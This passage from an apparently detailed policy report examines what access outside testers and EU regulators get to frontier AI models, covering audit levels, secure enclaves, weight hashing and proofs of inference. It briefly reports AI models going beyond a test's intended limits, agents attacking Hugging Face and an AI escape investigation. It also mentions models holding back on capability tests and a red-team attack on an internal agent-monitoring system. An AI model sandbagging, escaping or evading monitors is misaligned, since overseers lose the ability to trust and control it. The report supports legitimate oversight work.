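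| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; intended behaviour; subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents of the datasets; methods of selecting data; safety protections |
| Deployment | Standing instructions; the model's tools and permissions | Configurations for tools and data access; settings used when the model runs | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
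| Internal tests | Statements about the tests, including any conflicting results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well the safeguards work |
| Safety measures | List of measures; design and performance of the filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

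Dual-use topics have both legitimate and harmful uses. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into next-word probabilities, and a log-probability is the logarithm of one of those probabilities.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. AL3 might suit a step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results of outside evaluation. They believe frontier companies could clearly provide AL2 now. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

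The short descriptions of the levels don't always match the lists. Charnock and colleagues summarise AL1 as "minimal information", but it includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which they elsewhere class as substantial information. They also write that testers at AL1 have too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, although AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum of 20 business days. Two parties who agree on "AL1" without copying out the list could easily expect different things.

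### Assurance levels for audits

Brundage and colleagues define AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. At higher levels, the audit's conclusion covers more of the company and depends less on the company's own statements.

| Level | Duration and main access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, chain of thought and logits; a switch for the filters; written statements from the company; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any intentional concealment |
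| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing power and decisions; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; compromised hardware |
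| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independently selected teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

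At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value, so the auditor can conclude that the company's documents describe a sensible release process, but not that staff follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor bases conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered directly.

### AEF-1

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations and has no levels. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need at least open-ended query access and ideally access to the model's internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Brundage and colleagues add that AEF-1 prohibits making payment depend on the findings and requires evaluators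 to disclose conflicts of interest.

The standard calls for "sufficient" technical access to assess the characteristics in question, so somebody has to decide what is sufficient for each claim. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks and helped write AEF-1, leaves this judgement to its own staff. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received and how long it had them. If it considers the access insufficient for any relevant question, it says so in its public report.

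Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator can get adequate access. In a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running the models. Helping to write a test is different from having the computing power and model access to run it again, though this doesn't prove that Kenya could not have repeated the tests.

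### Where the schemes disagree

The schemes put the same kinds of access at different levels. Brundage and colleagues include logits at AAL-1, their lowest level, whereas Charnock and colleagues reserve log-probabilities for AL2 and full access to logits for AL3. A tester with only logits and ordinary queries would therefore have basic access under the first scheme but unusually deep access under the second.

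The schemes also differ on time. AL3 requires more than 20 business days, which could mean five weeks, but AAL-3 requires years. They differ because five weeks may be enough to study one model closely, but an auditor who wants to rule out undisclosed training runs has to keep watching the company.

In practice, the most important gap in the access levels concerns the company itself. Even AL3 doesn't include minutes of release decisions or interviews with the people who made them, so a tester could know a model better than most of the developer's staff do and still not know who approved its release. That is reasonable for a capability-testing scheme, but it means AL3 can't serve as a general label for "full access".

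*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google, calls for common access tiers. Until evaluators and developers agree on common tiers, readers can learn little from a level number unless they also know which scheme it comes from and what access the evaluators actually had. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Readers could use these details to interpret a result under any of the schemes.

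### What testers get by agreement

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) finds that most outside tests of frontier models still run through an API. It cites tests of unreleased versions, helpful-only versions and models that companies use only internally. Some testers also see the chain of thought.

Outside evaluators have often had very little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. OpenAI gave testers of GPT-5 longer, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had allowed outside evaluators more than 20 business days. OpenAI also told METR that its own results did not contradict METR's findings, which was useful to know, though METR could not verify it.

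A single access level would poorly describe the access METR had to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Its 10 business days with the model were half the minimum for AL1, but Anthropic also gave it benchmark scores and an interview, which went beyond the statements about internal tests that AL1 requires.

Government institutes have sometimes had deeper access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safety filters. They also shared details of the filters' design, their known weaknesses and the scores they gave individual requests. Charnock and colleagues treat this as evidence that AL2 is already possible.

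The deepest access has gone to evaluators working inside companies. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that the employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. During the six-day investigation at OpenAI in the summer, the evaluators read raw reasoning but could not query the main model or directly access infrastructure data. Both visits were shorter than the months AAL-2 requires. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement.

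### First claim: the model is below a capability threshold

Return to the framework that requires extra safeguards above a 60% success rate, and suppose that the threshold covers all hacking tasks of a certain kind, not just a fixed set of 50. The developer says that its new closed model is below this threshold. To check the claim, an outside tester needs:

- the threshold in a form that can be tested, including the permitted tools and number of attempts;
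- the version that the developer intends to release, and a helpful-only version with the filters off;
- the chain of thought, which may show whether the model failed, refused or held back;
- fine-tuning on the tester's own examples;
- the developer's best internal scores and the methods that produced them;
- enough computing power to match the settings in the threshold;
- notice of any later change to the model.

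This amounts to AL1 plus fine-tuning and a description of the internal test methods, both from AL2. The tester doesn't need activations, a copy of the weights or meeting minutes. An open-weight model would require more access, since anyone can modify it.

How long the work takes depends partly on how close the model is to the threshold. Say the model again solves 20 of the tester's 50 tasks, or 40%. The tasks are only a sample of the hacking problems that the threshold is about, so the tester should allow for chance in their selection. An approximate 95% upper bound is

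0.40 + 1.645 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 0.51.

The square root gives the typical sampling error, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% margin. A bound of 51% is well below the threshold. If the model had solved 26 tasks, or 52%, the bound would be about 64% and the test would be inconclusive. At that score, the tester would need about 110 tasks to bring the bound under 60%.

Sixty new hacking tasks take time to write and check. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build their own supporting software or rerun failed tests, so twenty business days is a sensible minimum for this claim. Testing a model near the threshold may take longer. Less time might be enough for a minor update if the tester already has suitable tasks.

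The calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks, not for the possibility that the tester failed to bring out the model's full ability. If the developer's own staff got a much higher score from the model, that would matter far more than results from another 60 tasks.

A tester can still report something useful if the developer refuses part of the access, but the favourable verdict has to be narrower.

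| What is missing | The most favourable verdict the tester can give |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | The product stayed below the threshold, but its refusals may hide a greater ability |
| Fine-tuning | Prompting did not bring the model up to the threshold |
| Chain of thought | The model scored below the threshold, but the tester had less chance of noticing that it held back |
| Internal results and methods | The model was below the threshold under the tester's settings, but the developer may have achieved more |
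| Time | Existing tests, run quickly, did not bring the model up to the threshold |

Outsiders need much less access to show that a claim is false than to confirm it. If the model clearly exceeds the threshold when tested through the public API under the permitted settings, the claim is false regardless of what the developer withheld.

### Second claim: the company followed its framework before release

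A tester could check much of this claim without ever querying the model. Suppose the framework says that staff must test each new model for hacking ability, send the results to a named safety officer, and obtain that officer's written approval before release. The auditor would:

1. obtain the version of the framework in force on the release date, and list every requirement that applied;
2. match each requirement to a record made at the time, such as a test log, a report or an approval;
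3. confirm that the model in the test records is the one that the company released;
4. rerun a sample of the tests to see whether staff carried them out as described;
5. interview the people who ran the tests, the officer who approved the release, and someone who was in a position to object.

An auditor therefore needs access only to the company's decision records, test logs and staff, plus enough use of the model to repeat some tests. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, this is mostly AAL-2 access. One of their example conclusions at that level is that auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. They allow months for AAL-2, but that includes time to examine the company's wider practices. A few weeks might be enough to check one release under a short framework if the records are in order. If the auditor also has to establish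 whether staff usually follow the procedure, the work will probably take months.

Samples can miss breaches. Imagine that the company made 40 changes to its models in a year, each of which required approval, and that four went ahead without it. An auditor who checked 10 of the changes at random would miss all four breaches about 30% of the time:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

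Checking 20 changes would cut the chance to about 5%, and checking all 40 would remove it if the records were genuine and complete. More access clearly helps here and adds little work, because each additional approval takes minutes to read.

Some promises are too vague to audit, however good the records are. Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for them "when available and feasible". An auditor can report whether an outside evaluation took place, but if none did, could hardly call that a breach without knowing how the company decided that one was inappropriate or infeasible.

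The auditor should judge each requirement separately as met, not met, or not established. If the company shares the test results but refuses to show the approval, the auditor can confirm that the tests took place but not that the company followed its framework. Without interviews, the auditor should conclude only that the documents are consistent with compliance, since staff may have written them afterwards or signed them without reading the results.

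Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite two standards from financial auditing, ISA 705 and AS 3105. Under those standards, an auditor who can't obtain enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, which is milder than concluding that the company broke a rule. The milder approach is usually right for AI audits too. A company has an innocent reason to withhold filter thresholds, because a leak would help attackers. A refusal to show a signed approval to an auditor bound by confidentiality is much harder to explain, and the auditor could reasonably treat the approval requirement as unmet until the company produces the document.

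### Whether more access is always better

More access can't make the evidence worse if testers are free not to use the extra access. But testers have limited money, time and staff, and whatever they use to gather one kind of evidence is unavailable for another.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000–$600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year. But deeper oversight does not always cost more. A company that released six models a year and bought an AAL-1 audit of each would spend $1.8–3.6 million, which may not be much less than continuous oversight would cost.

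Longer tests can also delay releases without producing better evidence. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much during a 20-day test that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the one the company releases. A short second test of the final version would help, but the developer would have to leave time for it.

The supply of specialists may be the tightest limit. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years, or about one every three and a half weeks. If each test had taken 20 business days, some would have overlapped. An institute that insisted on white-box work for every minor update would have fewer specialists for the models where they are most needed.

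Charnock and colleagues observe that extra information is less useful when the testing period is short, because evaluators don't have time to read and use it. Some kinds of access, such as log-probabilities, can partly make up for a short test because they give more precise scores from fewer runs. But documentation, however detailed, can't replace white-box access in a search for backdoors.

Deeper access can also cause harm. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Some cybersecurity tests lower safeguards to measure what a model can do, and OpenAI attributed the incidents to a combination of the test configurations, the controls and the models' growing abilities. A tester who asks for a model without safeguards therefore needs an environment that can contain it, and not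 every tester has one.

Developers tend to favour matching access to the purpose. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier AI companies, describes its members' approach as "fit-for-purpose" third-party assessments "where appropriate". The principle is sound, but a developer can use it to justify giving very little access. Judging by the two worked claims, it would be fairer to start from the verdict the developer wants and ask what evidence would support it. A company that wants an outsider to say its model cannot do something should expect to provide fine-tuning access. If it refuses, the outsider can still give the narrower verdict.

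The best reason to give testers more than the minimum is that they can't know in advance what they will need. METR learned only after starting work at OpenAI that its first set of transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that developers give embedded evaluators any further information they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and explain any refusal. Testers can then start with a manageable amount of material and ask for more when something looks wrong. This works only if they have time to use what they receive, and a tester with less than a week may not.

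## Protecting secrets and proving that the information is genuine

A developer may have good security reasons to refuse a tester's request. Nobody can take back stolen weights, and every extra person or computer with access to them gives thieves another way in. Even an honest tester's password could be stolen. Details of safeguards are even easier to misuse, because a list of prompts that get past a filter works without expensive hardware.

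Charnock and colleagues add that testers who review several companies could inadvertently pass knowledge from one to another. An evaluator who knows that a training method failed at one company may reveal something about that failure just by asking a pointed question at the next. Supervised access also takes staff time, and the employees who know how to arrange it safely may have little to spare.

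It is unclear how large these risks are. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by third parties unlikely, but give no rate for AI or any other industry. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and laboratories that test consumer products. This suggests that businesses find the risk worth taking, but doesn't show how often information leaks. Even a low leak rate in accounting wouldn't prove that sharing model weights is safe, because thieves can run a stolen model for years, whereas unpublished accounts soon go out of date. For the most dangerous secrets, it is therefore safer to design tests that don't give testers access to them than to rely on testers' discretion.

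### Giving access without giving copies

Developers can choose among several protections, and each one costs the tester something.

| Protection | What it protects | What the tester gives up | Use with frontier models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface that returns only results | Weights | Secrecy of the tests; any tool the developer has not provided | Routine for queries, rare for work on internal activity |
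| Secure enclave | Weights and test questions | Freedom to change the test without new approval | Tried with a small commercial model on one chip |
| On-site reading room | Documents and logs | Copies, and usually the tester's own software | Practical now, but slow |
| Limited account | Files outside the assignment | Freedom to follow a lead without asking | Practical now |
| Confidentiality agreement | Whatever the tester learns | Freedom to tell others | Practical now, but only deters leaks |

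With an interface, the developer runs the tester's instructions on its own servers and sends back the results. Casper and colleagues call the fullest version "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. A cap on outgoing data helps prevent copying. If the parameters take up one terabyte and the interface releases at most one gigabyte a day, copying them would take 1,000 days. The cap would not stop a tester from inferring facts about the model's design from much smaller outputs.

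Testers who want to reuse a set of secret questions also have to protect it, because the developer can see every question that arrives through an ordinary interface. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn that questions may end up in later training data even if the developer promises not to keep them. They cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

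### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents stay encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read them. Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and a tester can use one without showing each other their secrets.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
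2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The machine computes a short fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the list.
4. The developer and the tester each compare this list with the software they agreed on. Each also supplies a random number that must appear in the signed report, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.
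5. The developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
6. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Either side may also want to hide part of its code. The enclave can allow this if it checks that the hidden part calls only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

In August, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a commercial model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with questions that no model had ever processed, about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of private questions. A trial in 2024 had used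 only five test questions and GPT-2, a small model that had long been public.

Computing costs are no longer the main obstacle. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) reported that a prototype on Amazon's enclaves cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on ordinary graphics chips, but Trask and colleagues put the overhead of newer hardware below 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

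The trial gave AVERI weaker protection than the procedure can offer. Google had written some of the model's code in a way that AVERI could not inspect or check against the approved list, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer don't collude, but here the cloud operator was also the company AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. The arrangement protects well against accidental leaks, but a tester facing a developer determined to read the questions would do better with a different cloud company and an independent check of the report.

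The largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues call enclaves that span many machines the next milestone, so the trial does not show that the method works at frontier scale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that trusted results from one chip may give auditors too little information about a system that uses large numbers of them.

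Running a model in an enclave may also fail to keep prompts secret in practice. In November a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that the reseller OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. This does not establish that the enclave itself failed, because prompts can also leak from the software around it.

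### Rooms, accounts and agreements

Company records need simpler protections. In a reading room, the developer screens visitors, escorts them and lets them read documents that never leave the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a stricter confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team then relies on those members' judgement, which is better than relying on the developer's. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The summary would be a poor substitute for the documents, because a tester could not see what it had left out.

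Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically and give access only to the files a tester needs. The developer can also record every file the tester opens. This record helps trace leaks, but it also shows which files interest the tester, so the developer's security staff should not share it with the managers whose decisions are under review.

A confidentiality agreement does little about the knowledge that testers carry between rival companies, because testers cannot forget what they have learned. Assigning different testers to competing companies is more effective, although small testing organisations may not have enough specialists to do so.

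### Checking which model the tester received

Secrecy also creates a risk that the developer shows the tester something false or incomplete. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one frontier lab tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best score. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists cheaper substitutions that customers would struggle to notice, such as a smaller model, less precise weights or a shorter reasoning budget.

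A cryptographic hash can show whether two sets of weights are identical. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Take a toy model with the weights 12, 7, 30 and 5. Start with the first weight, then repeatedly multiply by 31, add the next weight and keep the last three digits:

12 × 31 + 7 = 379

379 × 31 + 30 = 11,779, which leaves 779

779 × 31 + 5 = 24,154, which leaves 154.

The fingerprint is 154. If the third weight were 31 instead of 30, it would be 185. This toy version has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a cheat could easily find other weights that also give 154. A real hash such as SHA-256 has 2^256 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

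The developer would give the tester the hash before testing starts, and the tester would recompute it from the weights under test. After release, the tester would compare it with the hash of the weights on the public servers. This last comparison is difficult because the tester couldn't verify a hash that the developer reported. Enclaves on the public servers could sign the report instead. Miller also describes public logs that would let auditors check later what ran on a given day. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes similar technology for protecting weights and customers' data.

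Two systems with the same weights can behave differently. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so their weights could have the same hash even though they answer some requests differently. The hash should therefore also cover the filters, standing instructions and settings. It will then change with every update, however trivial, and somebody will have to judge whether the update matters.

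If the public servers have no enclaves, a tester can check samples of the computation. Ong's *TOPLOC* describes a method that stores 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens (words or pieces of words). A verifier with the weights repeats the calculation and checks that the internal activity matches, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. According to Song, a related method called *DiFR* (2025) almost perfectly distinguished the original model from a version with its weights compressed to four bits.

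Song objects that these methods require the weights and the full conversation, which customers of a closed model never have. The objection is weaker for an auditor, who could run the check on the developer's premises. A tester with only query access can statistically compare answers from the tested model and the public one, but Song cites evidence that such comparisons fail when the provider sends 20% or less of the traffic to another model.

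### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it, such as a model's weights. The developer first commits to the weights by publishing a digital fingerprint of them. After the model answers, the developer's software expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials and proves that they hold. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the verifier picks one of about two billion points at random, a false equation will pass less than once in two million attempts. Real systems combine many such checks and add random numbers to hide the weights.

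Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which proves that a reply came from a particular model. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an efficient server needs to read the same text. Solberg reports in *Sable* (2026) that FlashProve handled a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them used for each token, and processed about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip.

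At that speed, proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours, which would be practical for an audit. But FlashProve's default proof covers only one token of the answer, and Solberg reports results only for passages of 1,024 tokens. An agent's attempt at a hacking task can run to millions of tokens, so these results do not show that proving such a test would be practical.

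Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies. For an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and cost 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A tester could use such proofs for spot checks. If a company secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, proofs of 300 randomly chosen replies would have a 95% chance of exposing it and would cost about $19 at Sable's price. The company would have to commit to its replies before learning which ones the tester had chosen. Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so it suits open-weight models.

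Both systems produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary servers round calculations differently depending on their hardware. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model ranked the same token as most likely as the original did 86.3% of the time. A developer that serves the original therefore cannot use such a proof to show exactly what its customers received. Song instead proposes checking random pieces of the original computation, allowing for rounding differences. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings are possible but require more resources.

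The computation needed to produce the proofs has fallen quickly, and they may become practical for closed frontier models. They would still show only that a particular model gave particular answers, which is not evidence of safety if the test was badly designed.

### Records, signatures and employees

A hash cannot show that a developer has handed over all its records. A tester who samples from the developer's list can find errors in the listed records but cannot find records missing from the list. To find those, the tester has to sample from another source, such as billing data, server logs or staff calendars. METR did this at OpenAI when it took random messages from the agents' board and found that most of their authors were missing from its transcripts. If a developer had left out 10% of its records, checking 30 random traces from an independent source would reveal a gap about 96% of the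 time.

A signed statement makes a named person accountable for facts that the tester cannot check, such as whether the company has trained any other model of similar size. It also gives that person a reason to check with colleagues before signing. It does not prevent honest mistakes like Anthropic's first answer about training pressure, so the statement should explain how the signer checked each fact.

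Employees can expose a false statement if they can speak safely. Suppose ten people know about hidden test results, and each has a 10% chance of reporting them. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 65%. Protection that raised each person's chance to 20% would raise the chance of at least one report to 89%. Real colleagues rarely decide independently, since fear of the same manager may silence all ten. Staff therefore need a private way to reach the tester, protection from retaliation, and contracts that don't forbid them to talk. These measures can't reveal a problem that nobody at the company has noticed.

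### Conflicts that engineering can and cannot remove

Engineering can largely resolve the conflict over access to the weights. Testers can already run many experiments without a copy of the weights, and enclaves can also hide the test questions from the developer. Extending enclaves to the largest models is difficult, but nothing in the trial with Gemini suggests it is impossible. The same hardware could also show that the tested model is the one running on the public servers.

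The conflict over safeguards will remain, because a tester has to understand a filter's weaknesses to judge whether it is good enough. Developers can limit how many people learn about those weaknesses, but they cannot hide them from everyone. Enclaves also work best for tests that both sides approve in advance, but investigators often learn what to look for only after they start. If a developer insists on approving every step, it can protect its secrets but also prevent a useful investigation.

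Deliberate concealment is the hardest problem. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to rule out material deception only at AAL-4, their highest assurance level. Until such audits are feasible, an auditor who has found no sign of concealment should report which records came from independent sources and which facts are supported only by the company's statements.

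## The European regulator's power to demand access

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, can fine a developer for withholding records, while a private tester who suspects withholding can only report it or refuse to give a verdict. The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers any company offering a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act calls these companies providers, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them.

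### From documentation to fines

Some duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act uses this term for risks that are specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and could do widespread harm to public health, safety or society as a whole.

| Provision | What it requires or allows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 53 and 55 | Providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model has systemic risk, they must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. | Without any request from the Commission |
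| Article 91 | The Commission can request this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. | At any time, with a stated purpose |
| Article 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can demand access to it. | When the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| Article 101 | The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. | When a provider intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, withholds information or refuses access |

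Providers have had the duties in the first row since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said beforehand that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory on that date. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now fine a company just for refusing an information request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

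*Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The office may check whether the model's provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, without first requesting information. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission's request for access must then state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

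### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 mentions APIs and source code and leaves other technical means open. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission may ask for:

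- access through an API, or internal access;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system during an interaction.

The regulator may also ask for every level of access the provider gives its own employees, and the regulation does not set this as an upper limit. On paper, this power goes beyond even AL3, the deepest access level for capability tests, which does not mention hosting infrastructure.

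The Commission can demand only access that is appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and its decision must specify the components, technical means, conditions and deadline. For example, to check whether a closed model's hacking ability is below a threshold, the Commission could easily justify demanding a helpful-only version and fine-tuning access, but would have more trouble justifying demanding a copy of the weights.

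The decision may also set a minimum speed, because a provider could otherwise grant access through an interface too slow for the evaluation to be practical. Suppose the evaluators want 500 attempts at long tasks, each using a million tokens. An interface that handled 100 tokens a second would need about 58 days, while one that handled 5,000 would need a little over a day. Article 2 also forbids other constraints that materially impede the work.

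The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This power is valuable because a developer that sees the test questions can work out what the regulator suspects. But the same logs would help investigators trace a leak or work out how an AI system escaped. Investigators learned why agents attacked Hugging Face largely from transcripts that OpenAI had kept. If the Commission runs dangerous tests without the provider's logs, it should keep equally good logs of its own, although the regulation does not require this.

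Neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions interviews with staff. The Commission can request documents and written answers under Article 91, but it would probably need the company's cooperation to question an engineer in private. Its powers are therefore better suited to finding out what a model can do than how a company decided to release it.

### Independent experts

The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. When judging their independence, it must consider the factors listed in Article 3 of the regulation: shared ownership, management, staff or resources; earlier appointments by the Commission; and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban on recent contracts would be simpler to apply, but it could exclude many of the most experienced experts, because outsiders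 who have tested unreleased models have mostly done so under agreements with developers.

Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess those protocols before it appoints anyone. A provider can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or whose security is inadequate. It may also do so if an objecting provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This strict standard of proof would make it hard for providers to delay an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another.

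Under Article 4, the Commission normally finds experts through an open call. It can keep a standing list and choose from it without another selection procedure, or hire experts under the EU's procurement rules. It can also directly appoint members of the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Direct appointment could save weeks after an incident, when a company may be repairing systems and deleting old data.

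### What evaluators receive under the Code of Practice

The Act describes providers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary code explains how to meet them. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Appendix 3.4 of that chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lists what a company that signs must give the teams that evaluate its models:

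- adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its activations, gradients, logits and chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, as appropriate for the risk and the method;
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, for which at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases;
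- enough computing power for long and repeated runs, with adequate staff and engineering support.

The list covers the company's own teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to outside evaluators. The company may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission.

The Code's appendix names the kinds of access, and its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so Charnock and colleagues are only partly right that the Code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. The company still makes the first decision about what is necessary. The 20 business days are an example, not a fixed minimum. METR had half that time with Claude Mythos 5.1, but this doesn't establish a breach, because Anthropic may have relied on other evaluators to meet its commitment.

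### When a company needs an outside evaluation

Companies that sign the Code must fully assess a model's systemic risk before they put it on the market, and again if later events undermine their case that the risk is acceptable. Independent outsiders must take part in the model evaluations unless one of two exemptions applies.

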